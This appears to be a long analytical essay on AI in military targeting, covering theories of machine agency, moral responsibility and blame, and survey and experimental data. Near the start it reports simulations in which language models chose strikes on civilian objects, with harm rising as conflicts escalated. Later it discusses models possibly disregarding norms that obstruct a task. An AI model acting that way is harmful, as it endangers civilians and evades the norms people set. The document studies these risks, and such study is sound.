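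All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and had a mean casualty score of 28.4, while Gemini 2.5 selected 0.90 and had a mean score of 17.6. Across the simulations, the mean casualty score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A model that looks cautious on its first decision may therefore behave differently after the conflict has escalated, and a single-question test would miss this.

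The figures are a poor guide to how current models would perform in military use. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 date from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. Drinkall also used ordinary commercial versions and did not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. He compared the models with one another, so the results do not show whether human staff would have chosen better targets. Newer models may understand the rule of distinction better, but that does not guarantee that they will follow it, and only new tests could show whether they do.

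The differences between the models may be the more lasting result. Drinkall argues that choosing a model for military use also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. If an army runs such a test before buying, then picks the faster model even though it attacks more civilians, it could not later claim to be surprised by the resulting deaths, because the test report would show what the officials who approved the purchase knew.

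## Whether machines can be agents in a social sense

After a bad strike, investigators can question the officials who chose a targeting model, but they would examine the model as equipment. That makes sense if the model is only a device. It is less clearly right if the model is a social agent, meaning something that others treat, or must treat, as a participant whose conduct counts as action. When an agent disappoints us, we may hold it to what we expected of it rather than just repair it as we would a device.

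People often confuse three claims: that people treat machines as agents, that machines change what people do, and that machines themselves take part in social life as agents. There is plenty of evidence for the first two, but it does not establish the third. Sailors curse their ships, and a minefield changes the routes patrols take, yet few people would call a ship or a minefield a participant in social life.

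### How people treat machines

Since the 1990s, researchers have found that people are polite to computers even when they know they are dealing with a machine. Elena Esposito (2017), in *Artificial Communication?*, cites experiments in which people rated a computer's work more favourably when they entered the rating on that same computer, as if to avoid offending it. Soldiers can also become attached to their equipment. Julie Carpenter, then at the University of Washington, interviewed American bomb-disposal personnel who had named their robots and felt sad or angry when an explosion destroyed one.

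But people don't treat machines quite as they treat each other. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews a 2019 experiment in which participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against either a human or a bot. The experimenters told some participants the truth about their partner and lied to others. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing a bot. In other studies, people were more willing to exploit a machine than a person and felt less guilty about it.

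Yasseri and colleagues conclude that responding to a partner's actions is separate from feeling indebted to the partner. A soldier may rely on a drone as he would on a comrade without feeling any obligation to it.

These experiments also show why the way people treat a machine is poor evidence of what the machine is. A bot's strategy had different effects depending on what participants had been told about the bot, so their behaviour partly reflected their own beliefs. Similarly, many participants in Kneer and Christen's study were willing to blame a machine for a bombing, but this doesn't show that the machine deserved blame.

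### Making a difference

Bruno Latour, the French sociologist best known for actor-network theory, would have counted a minefield as an "actant", his word for any person, animal or thing that makes a difference to a course of action. In a 1994 essay he discussed the American dispute over whether guns kill people or people kill people. He thought both slogans were wrong, because a man and a gun together can do things that neither could do alone, and having the gun can change what the man wants. Someone who meant only to hurt an enemy may end up killing him.

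*Material Agency*, an article on whether objects can have agency, calls the reasoning behind this view an "argument by parity". If a person and a technology are so well coordinated that together they make up an activity, there is supposedly no principled reason to call only the person an agent.

Latour's approach can help investigators look beyond the last person to approve a target. The outdated database entry for the school in Minab was an actant, since the missiles might not have hit the school if somebody had corrected the entry. An investigator who followed Latour would list the entry alongside the officers, the separate system that held the analyst's note, and the order for an overwhelming opening assault.

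But she could not tell from the list whom to question. The entry and the officer both affected the outcome, but only the officer could have asked for a newer photograph. An activity may need both a person and a thing, but they do not necessarily contribute in the same way.

Latour used a minimal definition of an agent, as anything that changes what people do, so that he would not have to decide in advance what matters. He did not claim that guns have intentions. His definition covers walls as well as machines, so a drone's being an agent in this sense is no reason to think that it can do wrong.

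### Grading agency

The German sociologists Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, in *Technik und Handeln*, ask whether we should reserve the word "action" for the intended behaviour of conscious humans or extend it to advanced technology. They prefer to grade agency into three levels. Rammert (2008) describes these levels in English in *Where the action is* and criticises Latour for flattening the differences between them.

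| Level | What it requires | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Having an effect | A mine that explodes under a lorry |
| Contingency | Selecting between options, so that something else could have happened | A drone that changes its route when an enemy jams its signal |
| Intentionality | Behaviour that people direct or interpret in terms of beliefs and aims | A lieutenant who lets a bus cross a bridge because she knows what her orders are for |

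Each level also has degrees. A drone that picks one of three stored routes has a lower degree of contingency than one that works out a new route. Rammert thinks talk of agency adds nothing to our understanding of simple tools, or even of a heating system that adjusts to the temperature. Such talk becomes useful when parts of a system search for new information and change how they behave.

People don't always act at the highest level either. According to Rammert, only about 5 percent of what people do involves reflected intentions, and most of the rest is routine. An officer who approves every name on her list may therefore be acting at a lower level than the software that selected the names. This fits Douer and Meyer's finding that a person can add very little to a good machine's work. But Rammert also notes that people switch to reflection when something irritates them. The officer might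 stop at a name she recognises. We can also ask her afterwards why she did not stop at the others.

The scale is most useful at the level of contingency, where we can observe whether a system has options and how it selects between them. At the level of intentionality, Rammert looks at whether people use the language of intentions to control or interpret something, without defining what an intention is. He accepts that a chess program cannot literally intend to win, though engineers can build it as if it did. A high grade at this level therefore partly reflects how people talk about a machine, and they might talk about it the same way even if it had no intentions.

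### Luhmann's stricter test

Niklas Luhmann set a much higher standard for taking part in social life. In his theory, society consists of communications, not people. Society could not exist without people's thoughts, but they belong to what he called its environment, because nobody can put a thought directly into a conversation.

Luhmann held that each communication combines three selections: information, utterance and understanding. The information is what somebody conveys, and the utterance is the act of conveying it in a particular way and for some reason. Understanding occurs when a receiver distinguishes the information from the utterance and so realises that somebody is telling him something. Communication is complete only with understanding, so a radio message that nobody hears is not yet communication.

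Communication can take place even when the receiver wrongly thinks that someone is signalling to him, as when a soldier scratches his helmet and the man behind him takes this for a signal to halt. A scout can learn from tyre tracks in the mud that lorries passed in the night, but this is not communication, because he does not think that anyone is telling him so. If he suspects that the enemy laid the tracks for him to find, they become communication, and he can ask himself whether to believe what they suggest.

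Luhmann also thought that communication requires double contingency. When two patrols meet at a narrow bridge, for example, each could cross or wait. Each wants to base its choice on what the other will do, and both know this. A landslide might also block the bridge or not, but that does not depend on any expectation about what the patrols will do.

On this view, a machine that only changes people's behaviour is no more a participant than a landslide is. To take part fully, it would have to understand, which Luhmann thought only conscious minds could do.

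### A doll, a robot and a networked algorithm

Esposito, a sociologist who works with Luhmann's theory, asks what happens to it when one side of a conversation does not think. She starts from Luhmann's definition of communication, which does not refer to what the sender has in mind. The receiver has to think but cannot access the sender's thoughts anyway, so the sender could be a machine.

Luhmann claimed to communicate with his box of index cards. He had built it up over decades and linked the cards to one another, so looking something up led him to combinations he had not planned. Esposito takes this claim seriously. The box had no intentions, but his queries produced answers that had not existed before.

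She then distinguishes cases by where the surprise comes from:

- A child who talks to a doll supplies both sides of the conversation. The doll does nothing, and the child projects onto it everything that it seems to want or say.
- A robotic toy reacts to what the child does, which makes the projection easier. The child sees her own behaviour from another angle, as she might in a mirror. Esposito calls this virtual contingency, because there are two perspectives but still only one observer.
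- A networked algorithm draws on what many other people have done. Its user therefore meets a perspective that is not her own, although it does not belong to the machine either. Esposito calls this virtual double contingency.

Her main example of the last case is PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine. It ranked a web page by the number and rank of the pages that linked to it, without analyzing its content. The algorithm did not have to understand the page because the people who made the links had already judged it. Users received a ranking that nobody had thought of, based on millions of people's choices about what to link to.

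Targeting software might flag a house because the phones inside behave like phones that analysts previously connected with an armed group. An officer can learn something from this that no analyst had noticed. But if those analysts mistook market traders for fighters, the software will repeat their mistake as if it were a discovery about the house.

Esposito opens her article by calling algorithms social agents, but she denies that they understand anything and leaves open whether dealing with them is communication. Her position is more modest than the opening suggests, namely that a machine can surprise and inform people, and that they can respond to it as they would to a partner, even though it understands nothing.

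Her claim that no algorithm can generate possibilities that are not implicit in the data people supply now looks too strong. Her example was AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move no expert would have considered. It learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. Two months after her article appeared, the company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and beat the earlier version 100 to 0. People still supplied the rules of Go, which define exactly what counts as winning. War has no such rules, so a program that practises only against itself may learn tactics that fail against a real enemy.

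### Spreen's account of weapons

Spreen uses Esposito's theory to argue that weapons are not social agents. He begins with her point that somebody must eventually understand what a computer produces. A machine can prompt communication, as an alarm prompts people to ask what is wrong, but it cannot complete it.

Spreen therefore calls technical systems that people operate "semi-autonomous" rather than strictly autonomous. He uses the term more broadly than the Pentagon does in its directive. A drone that searches a valley and picks its own targets is autonomous under the directive, but Spreen considers it semi-autonomous as long as an army operates it.

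Spreen then explains why people nevertheless see such machines as actors. He uses Isaac Asimov's story about a girl called Gloria and her robot playmate Robbie. Gloria knows that Robbie is a machine but treats him as a person. According to Spreen, Robbie takes part in their games only because Gloria makes sense of what he does and projects agency onto him. If Gloria were a robot too, nobody would understand anything, and the two would not be communicating.

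Organisations have to turn unclear data into something they can act on. A sensor operator sees a blurred shape and reports a tank, and headquarters then works with the report instead of the blurred shape. Luhmann called this the absorption of uncertainty. He wrote in 1966 that every contribution to it, including a machine's, carries responsibility. But he distinguished this responsibility (*Verantwortung*) from accountability (*Verantwortlichkeit*), the liability for errors that organisations assign to social roles.

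A machine can have responsibility in Luhmann's sense even if nobody can blame it, because this sense is close to what Douer and Meyer call causal responsibility, a share in producing the result. If a radar filter meant to remove birds from the display removes an attacking drone, the filter contributed to the disaster. The army must answer for relying on the filter, and can assign that duty to whoever approved it or was commanding the base.

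This separation is useful, but Spreen's broad use of "semi-autonomous" creates a problem. He asks whether a weapon is autonomous if someone in a clearly defined role is accountable for its use. If the answer is no, an army could make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous by naming an accountable officer, even though the weapon would still select the same targets in the same way. Accountability and target selection are separate questions, and the Pentagon's definition distinguishes them better.

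### Two machines and no reader

We can test Spreen's remark about a robot Gloria on a more serious case. At 2:10 one night, a surveillance drone detects an object that its software classifies as a missile launcher. It sends the position, the classification and a confidence score of 93 percent to an armed drone, which is set to attack at 90 percent or more. At 2:13 the armed drone destroys the object. Nobody reads the data until 6:00, when an officer opens the log and learns from a photograph that the object was a lorry carrying irrigation pipes.

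By Luhmann and Spreen's concept of communication, the drones did not communicate, because nobody understood the data that passed between them. Esposito's concept is wider but still requires a person who thinks at the receiving end, so it also excludes the drones' exchange. Rammert uses a separate term, "intra-activity", for what goes on between technical objects. He thinks researchers should trace it when the objects have many options, because they could not otherwise explain the result.

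His advice seems sensible, because exchanges between machines can look social from outside. Yasseri and colleagues mention Wikipedia-editing programs that got into long-running conflicts with one another. Two programs can keep undoing each other's edits simply because their rules conflict, without the grievances that a quarrel between people would involve, so the pattern alone doesn't show that either program is an agent.

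The lorry driver's family and the enemy's general may understand the strike long before the officer does. They learn of it within minutes and probably take it as the army's decision. In Luhmann's terms, the strike becomes a communication as soon as they see it as a message, even though nobody on the army's side chose to send one. The general may retaliate for that decision at 4:00, before the army's own officers discover it at 6:00.

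Spreen's account is reasonable about the aftermath. Engineers should examine the drones, while the army has to explain why it connected them, who set the threshold and who decided that nobody needed to read the data. But the account is less reassuring about the three minutes before the strike. Luhmann stressed that someone who understands a communication can accept or reject it. A human gunner who receives a report of a launcher might reply that he has seen farm lorries on that road all week. The armed drone could reject only what its software and settings allowed it to, and a score of 93 percent met the threshold.

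An officer who read the data at 2:11 would have restored this possibility if she had time to look at the photograph. If she had only confirmed the score, her understanding that the system was reporting a launcher would have made this communication in Luhmann's sense, but the driver would have been no better protected.

### Whether language models understand

The conclusion that the drones did not communicate depends on the premise that machines cannot understand. Spreen supports this premise with John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters, and he follows the rules to produce other characters in reply. His answers look to them like a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding,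 since a computer also only manipulates symbols according to rules.

The best-known objection is that the man is only part of a system, and that the man, the rules and the paper together might understand Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise all the rules and would still understand nothing. Philosophers have argued about this since 1980, and better language models do not settle it, because Searle already assumed that the answers were perfect. Spreen adds that machines cannot understand "at least not yet", which fits badly with his use of Searle. Searle's argument implies that no digital computer will ever understand just by running a program, so if better programs could understand some day, the argument does not show that today's cannot.

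Esposito's later articles show that the premise has become hard to treat as obvious. In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, Esposito (2025) still writes that algorithms understand nothing of the content they process. In *Answer engines and other communication partners*, she calls the dispute about language models insoluble for the time being. Researchers disagree about what understanding is and often cannot trace how a model reaches its answers. She also mentions the possibility that the models have a nonhuman form of understanding.

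She proposes to set this question aside and study how people communicate with the models. Someone who uses a search engine communicates through it with the people who wrote the pages it finds, whereas someone who asks a language model a question communicates with the model itself, because it composes an answer that may not exist anywhere else. This fits a staff officer's experience well. An officer who asks a model to summarise 40 reports may get a sentence that none of their authors wrote, and cannot ask any of them what it means.

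Setting the question aside works as long as a person reads the machine's answer. If only another machine receives it, whether the two communicated depends on whether the receiving machine understood. If the armed drone ran on a language model, it might receive the sentence "launcher under the trees, two people beside it" and ask what the people were doing.

Luhmann defines understanding as distinguishing what somebody says from the fact that they are saying it, which suggests a way to test such a model. Researchers could give it the same sentence from a reliable scout, a scout who is often wrong, and a radio that the enemy captured yesterday. A model that only processed the information would respond the same way each time. One that asked for confirmation in the doubtful cases, including cases unlike any in its training, would be doing much of what Luhmann's definition requires. Current models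 can do this at least in simple written cases. Passing the test would not prove that a model grasps meaning as people do, but we also judge whether other people understand us largely by how they respond.

Language models weaken but do not refute the premise that no machine understands. They weaken Spreen's point about accountability less, because he ties accountability to social roles rather than comprehension. Giving a program the title of targeting officer would not make it accountable, although Yasseri and colleagues report that labels such as "assistant" or "manager" can change how people respond to the same technology. An army would still need somebody to answer for the program's errors.

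### How practice changes what seems appropriate

Machines may change what armies regard as acceptable force whether or not anyone counts them as agents. Hendrik Huelss makes this argument in *Norms are what machines make of them* and has also developed it with fellow international relations scholar Ingvild Bode. He uses "norms" to mean standards of appropriate action, which are broader than legal rules. For instance, the law requires feasible precautions, but officers also have a sense of how much checking is enough.

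Scholars of international relations usually assume that governments deliberate about what is right, write it into a rule, and then expect armed forces to follow it. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is an example. Huelss thinks standards can also develop out of practice. People get used to a practice, it comes to seem normal, and they then judge the next case by it.

He takes this idea from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who described how modern governments derive standards from observation. In the 18th century, officials collected figures on smallpox deaths, worked out the normal rate for each age group and place, and tried to bring the worst rates closer to it, without having to decide beforehand what the rate should be. Surveillance software can work similarly if it learns the usual traffic in a district and flags departures from it. A man who drives at three in the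 morning then looks suspicious because few others do, although no law forbids it and he may be a baker on his way to work.

The same could happen to the standard for reviewing targets. For example, a headquarters might introduce new software, and the average review might fall from ten minutes to one over a year as the list of names grows. New officers would learn the job at that pace. By the second year, a captain who took ten minutes would have to explain why she was slow, although nobody had ordered shorter reviews. The law may follow, because lawyers could judge which checks are feasible by what officers usually do. A normative expectation about care would then have adapted to the facts, as a cognitive expectation does.

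This would not require the software to be an agent. A faster filing system might have had the same effect. It doesn't require advanced technology either. Huelss thinks that even human-piloted drones influence people's sense of what is normal, because the operators see the world as the drones' sensors and software present it.

His article is theoretical, so it explains how norms might change but does not measure whether they have. Commanders may have bought the software because they already wanted more targets, in which case it served a change already under way. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing headquarters that face the same demand for targets but use different software, and asking their officers how long a proper review should take.

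Practice can wear down a norm but does not always do so, and a disaster may lead people to reaffirm it. Recent events suggest both. American and Russian delegates removed the human check on targets from the UN experts' text, as one would expect of governments that want the law to fit their practice, though they may simply have wanted to avoid a restriction. But after the strike on the school in Minab, investigators and members of Congress did not accept out-of-date records as a normal part of war.

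### Suchman on machine autonomy

Huelss draws on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who objects to the way people talk about autonomous machines. In a 2016 essay, she and Jutta Weber argue that agency is "an effect of particular human-machine configurations" rather than an attribute of either humans or machines. In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (2026), Kropp and Renner take a similar view of automation in therapy and use the term "co-agency".

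On this view, calling a drone autonomous credits it with something that a whole arrangement of people and equipment achieves. The developer of the Ukrainian "Terminator" drones said that his team just launches them. But people had also collected the images used to train the software, decided what it should treat as a target, and chosen the area. These people are easy to forget when a sentence reads "the drone found and killed soldiers". Such wording also suits companies that want to sell a remarkable machine, and it would suit an officer who wanted to avoid questions about where he had sent it.

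Suchman's objection goes back to a study of photocopiers that she published in 1987, while working for Xerox. She filmed people using a copier with a built-in help system that could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button or opening a cover. When users misunderstood an instruction, the system often displayed the next message as if they had followed it correctly. Users treated the copier as a partner in a conversation, so they took the message as a comment on what they had just done.

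A weapon can have the same limitation, with worse results. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands is signalling surrender, and any enemy soldier who sees him will probably understand. If a drone's sensors and software register only a warm shape in a certain uniform, his signal won't change what the drone does, and it may hit him while he is still surrendering.

Suchman's view may seem to imply that responsibility, like agency, belongs to the whole arrangement, which is a difficulty because an arrangement cannot appear before a court. In later work, however, she has argued that people and machines can shape each other without being equals. People design these arrangements and can change them. In the case of the irrigation lorry, investigators could find out who connected the two drones, who set the threshold at 90 percent and who decided that nobody had to read the data before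 a strike. They would question those people as well as taking the drones apart to see what went wrong.

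## Whether machines can bear duties and blame

Investigators who take the two drones apart assume that the drones had no duties to the lorry driver. His family can say that an officer should have looked at the photograph before the strike. If they say that the drone should have spared him, they may mean only that a better drone would have. The drone wronged him only if it is a moral agent, which means that it can understand moral requirements and act on reasons, and so can have duties and deserve blame. A three-year-old can take part in conversations without being a moral agent, and so could a machine.

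### What a moral agent must be able to do

Toni Erskine, an international relations scholar at the Australian National University, defines a moral agent as one that can deliberate, reflect on its actions and their probable outcomes, evaluate its reasons for acting, and act on its conclusions. The lieutenant who lets a bus full of refugees cross a closed bridge does all of this. She considers whether to fire, foresees what would happen to the passengers, asks whether her order is a good enough reason to kill them, and holds fire. She would still be a moral agent if she fired, as most murderers are, because "moral" refers here to what an agent is able to do, not to how well it behaves.

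Someone can pass the test and still not be blameworthy for a particular act. Erskine gives the example of a soldier who shoots a civilian because somebody is holding a gun to her head. We may excuse the soldier, but excuses don't apply to a drone whose camera fails, because the drone had no duty.

The standard for moral agency is fairly low. Erskine follows the British philosopher Onora O'Neill, who points out that people reason imperfectly, know little and depend on others, yet most adults count as moral agents. A machine would not have to be perfectly rational either. Young children and some people with severe mental illness don't meet the standard, so being human is not enough. Erskine thinks being human is not necessary either, because some organisations meet it.

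### Persons, institutions and "synthetic" agents

In Erskine's view, an organisation can bear duties and blame if it has an identity beyond that of its members, lasts over time, regards itself as a unit, and can carry out its decisions. It also needs a procedure that lets it review its reasons and commit to a policy its members would not have chosen individually. Most states and large companies meet these conditions. The G7 and "coalitions of the willing" lack such a procedure, so we have to direct our demands at their member states.

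An army that has bombed a hospital can hold an inquiry, conclude that its rules for checking targets were too lax, and rewrite them, without any single officer doing all the thinking. Erskine adds that only a group can wage war, so blaming only individuals for a war of aggression would misdescribe it.

Her third category, the "synthetic" moral agent, is a hypothetical machine that would pass the same test. She compares the three categories partly by asking whether each agent is also a moral patient, meaning something to which others owe concern for its own sake.

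| | Person | Institution | Synthetic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the deliberating | Her own mind | People following shared procedures | Its own software |
| Is it a moral patient? | Yes | No, though its members are | No, if it cannot suffer |
| Do social roles and expectations shape it? | Yes | Yes | Very little, Erskine expects |
| Military example | A soldier | An army or a state | None so far |

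People can easily misjudge whether a machine bears responsibility. Erskine retells the story of a mine-clearing robot, built like a stick insect, that lost a leg with each mine it set off and kept crawling on the rest. The colonel in charge stopped the test when the robot was down to its last leg because he found the test inhumane. People may attribute responsibility to a machine that talks, just as he attributed suffering to this much simpler one.

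Erskine argues that a moral agent does not need consciousness or emotion, since armies have neither. But armies are made up of people who have both, and an army can grasp what a child's death means because some of its members do. A machine would have no such members. Institutions such as armies show that a moral agent need not be a human being, but they are weaker evidence that one could exist without human beings. Erskine may still be right that a machine could be a moral agent.

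### Why today's machines fail the test

According to Erskine, machines fall short of moral agency mainly because they lack the right kind of autonomy. The Phalanx system that defends ships can search for a missile, track it, shoot at it and check whether it hit, all without help, but she calls this autonomy merely reactive. A moral agent needs "reflexive" autonomy, which is the ability to evaluate and revise the program people gave it and to choose to act otherwise for its own reasons. Until a machine can do this, its plans remain those of its engineers and operators.

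We should not take the part about revising its program too literally. A weapon that keeps learning in the field already changes its own settings, but without evaluating whether the change is good. People cannot rewrite their neurons, and they get most of their values from parents and teachers, but they can come to reject something they were taught. A soldier brought up to despise the enemy may change her mind after a prisoner shares his food with her. A machine would do the equivalent if it concluded, for a good reason, that a goal its designers gave it was wrong, and acted on that conclusion.

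Erskine's conclusion that no current machine is a moral agent is less obvious for language models than for the Phalanx. Language models can list considerations for and against a strike, criticise their own first answer and refuse a request. But developers train them to refuse certain requests, and a model may not act on the reasons it writes down, so it is doubtful whether those reasons are its own in Erskine's sense. Her conclusion seems right for the weapons armies are known to use, and for the most capable models it is a reasonable judgement about a disputed matter. She takes no position on whether a machine could ever be a moral agent.

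Her test is also a problem for anyone who wants weapons that are both fully autonomous and certain to obey the ethics of war. A weapon that can really choose can choose to break the rules, and if its program makes that impossible, as Arkin's "ethical governor" is supposed to, it is not choosing. Erskine is right that nobody could guarantee the conduct of a true moral agent, but designers might settle for the reliability of a conscientious officer, who could shoot her prisoners but never will. Armies trust such officers partly because they know them and partly because they can punish those who betray that trust, and it is unclear what would replace these reasons in the case of a machine.

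### Two ways of misplacing responsibility

Erskine describes two mistakes that people could make about responsibility in war. They are already at risk of the first, which is assigning duties to something that cannot bear them. South Korea's Super aEgis II is an armed sentry turret that can find, track and shoot people by itself, but its makers require an operator to enter a password and give a manual command before it fires. An operator who accepts every target it proposes may come to feel that she is only relaying the turret's decision. The engineer Mary Cummings calls this a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves from what they do.

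People may also feel less responsible because they think they share responsibility with someone else. Two officers who check the same list can each be fully responsible for it, but each may feel only half responsible. If software replaces one of them, no one feels responsible for the other half. Something similar may have happened before the strike on the school in Minab, if officials are right that staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

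Erskine expects governments to make the same mistake when software estimates threats and casualties for them, so that a cabinet might go to war believing that an algorithm had made the decision. This is conjecture, since the evidence on automation bias mostly concerns individuals. Ministers might check each other's reliance on the software, or each might assume that someone else had checked.

The second mistake, which could arise only if synthetic moral agents existed, would be to assume that they would behave like good soldiers. Erskine doubts that they would, because soldiers have motives for restraint that a machine would lack. Soldiers know what pain is, can feel for an enemy, and care what others think of them. A soldier who accepts an enemy's surrender may also hope that the enemy will accept his own. She grants, however, that a machine without hatred might commit fewer atrocities.

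States cannot feel pain either, yet they respond to reputation and reciprocity. Erskine could reply that this is because the people who run them do. She also describes algorithms as a fixed snapshot of their makers' norms, which fits older software better than a language model that can process new instructions and objections. Such a model may have learned our norms very well but might still disregard them when they got in the way of its task, so her warning seems sensible even if some of her reasons for it are out of date.

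### A robot that responds to criticism

*Killer Robots* assumed that nobody could sensibly hold a weapon responsible. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, disputes this. It argues that a useful military robot would have to learn from experience, because it would deal with people, whose behaviour is too varied for a fixed set of rules. People learn how to behave partly from the criticism of others, so a robot that works among them should also be able to recognise criticism and respond to it properly.

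The essay calls the mechanism for this "machine guilt". The robot would register that it had done something wrong and how serious it was, and this would cause it to revise how it assesses similar actions. It would not feel anything. The author thinks engineers could leave out the capacity for pain, and that human guilt also serves, at least partly, to correct errors.

The essay applies this to Sparrow's case of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Suppose the aircraft knew that another enemy unit had recently pretended to surrender and then opened fire. It would then have acted on a reason. The reason was a bad one because these soldiers had laid down their weapons and were all waving white flags. The essay holds that if the aircraft can take in that criticism and do better next time, it could be responsible and blameworthy for the bombing.

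A robot that changes whenever somebody criticises it is not yet responding to moral reasons. Suppose it spares some prisoners, and a colonel reprimands it for wasting fuel on guarding them. If it adjusts to his disapproval, it becomes more likely to kill the next group. A robot fit for blame would have to tell the colonel that he was wrong, as a decent soldier would, and this requires much of the reflexive autonomy that Erskine demands.

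The robot in the essay also has narrow moral abilities. It can tell combatants from civilians but not students from professors. Something that knows so little about people might learn that white flags count against firing, but it is hard to see how it could understand why killing prisoners is wrong. This part of the essay is dated in a way that helps its case, because language models now have far broader knowledge than its author expected military robots to have.

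### Punishment or repair?

Sparrow held that we cannot punish what cannot suffer, and therefore cannot hold a machine responsible. The step from punishment to responsibility is doubtful, because people blame states and companies, which cannot suffer either. A machine's inability to suffer may therefore rule out punishing it without ruling out blaming it.

Punishing someone normally means deliberately imposing something unwelcome on them because they committed an offence. According to an article in The Gradient, whether we have reason to punish robots depends on why we punish people. If the reason is that offenders deserve to lose something, a robot that cannot suffer and wants nothing for itself has nothing to lose. If the reason is to deter others, dismantling one drone will not deter the other drones. Reform looks like a more promising reason, since engineers can change how a robot behaves.

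We can test whether that change is punishment or repair. Suppose an army has 500 drones with the same software, and one of them bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Engineers retrain the software and install it on all 500. This is sensible as a repair, but as a punishment it would be unjust to the 499 drones that did nothing. The engineers would also have made the change if they had found the fault in a simulation, whereas no court may punish a pilot for a crime he would have committed. Once the software works properly, nothing remains to be done to the drone, but a court may still sentence a war criminal who is too old to fight again.

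Retraining therefore looks like repair, even if an angry officer's criticism prompted it. A harder case would be a robot that changes because someone convinces it. Suppose an officer explains that these soldiers kept their right to surrender even though other soldiers had abused it. The next day the robot spares an ambulance, although an enemy unit had used a different ambulance to carry weapons. The officer has done roughly what a sergeant does with a recruit, and nobody has replaced a part or imposed a penalty. If robots could reliably change in response to good arguments and resist bad ones, blaming them might make sense as a way of reasoning with them.

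People might also want to punish the aircraft to condemn the bombing publicly. The relatives of the dead might take some satisfaction in watching the army scrap it. But the army could condemn the bombing more clearly by apologising for it, and scrapping the aircraft in public could distract attention from the general who sent it.

### Whom people blame

The legal philosopher John Danaher worries that people will want to punish someone even when nobody deserves it. He calls this a retribution gap and thinks it could lead people to punish scapegoats or lose trust in the law. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, answers that the desire to punish cannot justify punishing anyone when a robot does harm and nobody is clearly to blame. He thinks people should take responsibility for these feelings, much as they should for implicit biases. This advice is reasonable, but it doesn't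 establish how strong the feelings are or at whom people direct them.

In a 2012 experiment that The Gradient describes, the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues had a robot called Robovie judge a game. Participants had to find seven objects. All of them found more, but Robovie insisted they had found only five. The experimenters secretly controlled the robot, but 71 percent of participants thought it was acting by itself. Afterwards 65 percent held it accountable to some degree, whereas none would have held a vending machine accountable. Little was at stake, so the result may not apply to killing.

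Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested Sparrow's case. They recruited 398 people online and analysed the answers of 307, excluding those who failed an attention check, answered the first question in under 15 seconds or were not native speakers. Participants read about General Smith, who sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

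Participants rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were on scales from 1 to 7. They rated causal and moral responsibility separately to avoid confusing the two. They rated the bombing about equally wrong in both versions.

The pilot clearly affected the ratings of moral responsibility. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 is large.

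| | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 103 | 87 | 117 |
| How much more responsible Woods was than EMEX2 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| How much more responsible the general was if he sent EMEX2 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Across the three countries, the type of pilot accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in ratings of the pilot, leaving aside differences between countries, and about 8 percent in ratings of the general. Participants held the machine less responsible than the human pilot, but still responsible. Its average rating was significantly above the midpoint of the scale both overall and in the United States and Germany, but did not differ significantly from the midpoint in Japan.

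The Japanese participants also gave higher ratings to the general who sent the machine, contrary to Oimann and Salatino's summary. They differed from the Americans and Germans in rating the general who sent Woods clearly above the midpoint as well.

Kneer and Christen write that participants partly excused the human commander when he worked with a machine. This is true only in comparison with the human pilot, Woods, and it is not clear that participants were too lenient. Woods bombed prisoners on purpose, while the commander had ordered an attack on a factory, so it seems fair to hold Woods more responsible.

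When the researchers averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the human team and the mixed one. They take this as support for Danaher, because participants seemed to want about as much responsibility assigned in both cases. But with only about 50 people per version in each country, they could have missed a modest difference. The researchers also did not ask whether anyone should be punished, and people can think someone responsible without wanting him punished. They cite an experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl in which superiors escaped punishment more easily if they had delegated a task to a machine instead of a person.

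Kneer and Christen suggest that participants may have overestimated what such systems can do, or spoken of the machine as an agent without really believing it was one. A simpler possibility is that participants believed the story, which described a system fully capable of making its own decisions. Such a system might well pass Erskine's test. The participants' answers show that people will blame a machine described to them this way, which gives manufacturers and generals a reason to describe their weapons in the same terms.

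### What people accept

People's views on which uses of AI are acceptable are separate from their views on whom to blame. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, report a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos carried it out between January 28 and March 2, 2026, so it ended two days after the strike on the school in Minab. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses involved lethal force and three did not, and within each group the machine had more or less independence. These are the average ratings in four of the countries:

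| Use of AI | Germany | France | Italy | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.19 | 5.08 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.10 | 5.08 | 5.10 | 4.94 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.91 | 5.06 | 5.14 | 4.71 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 5.04 | 4.67 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.93 | 4.45 |
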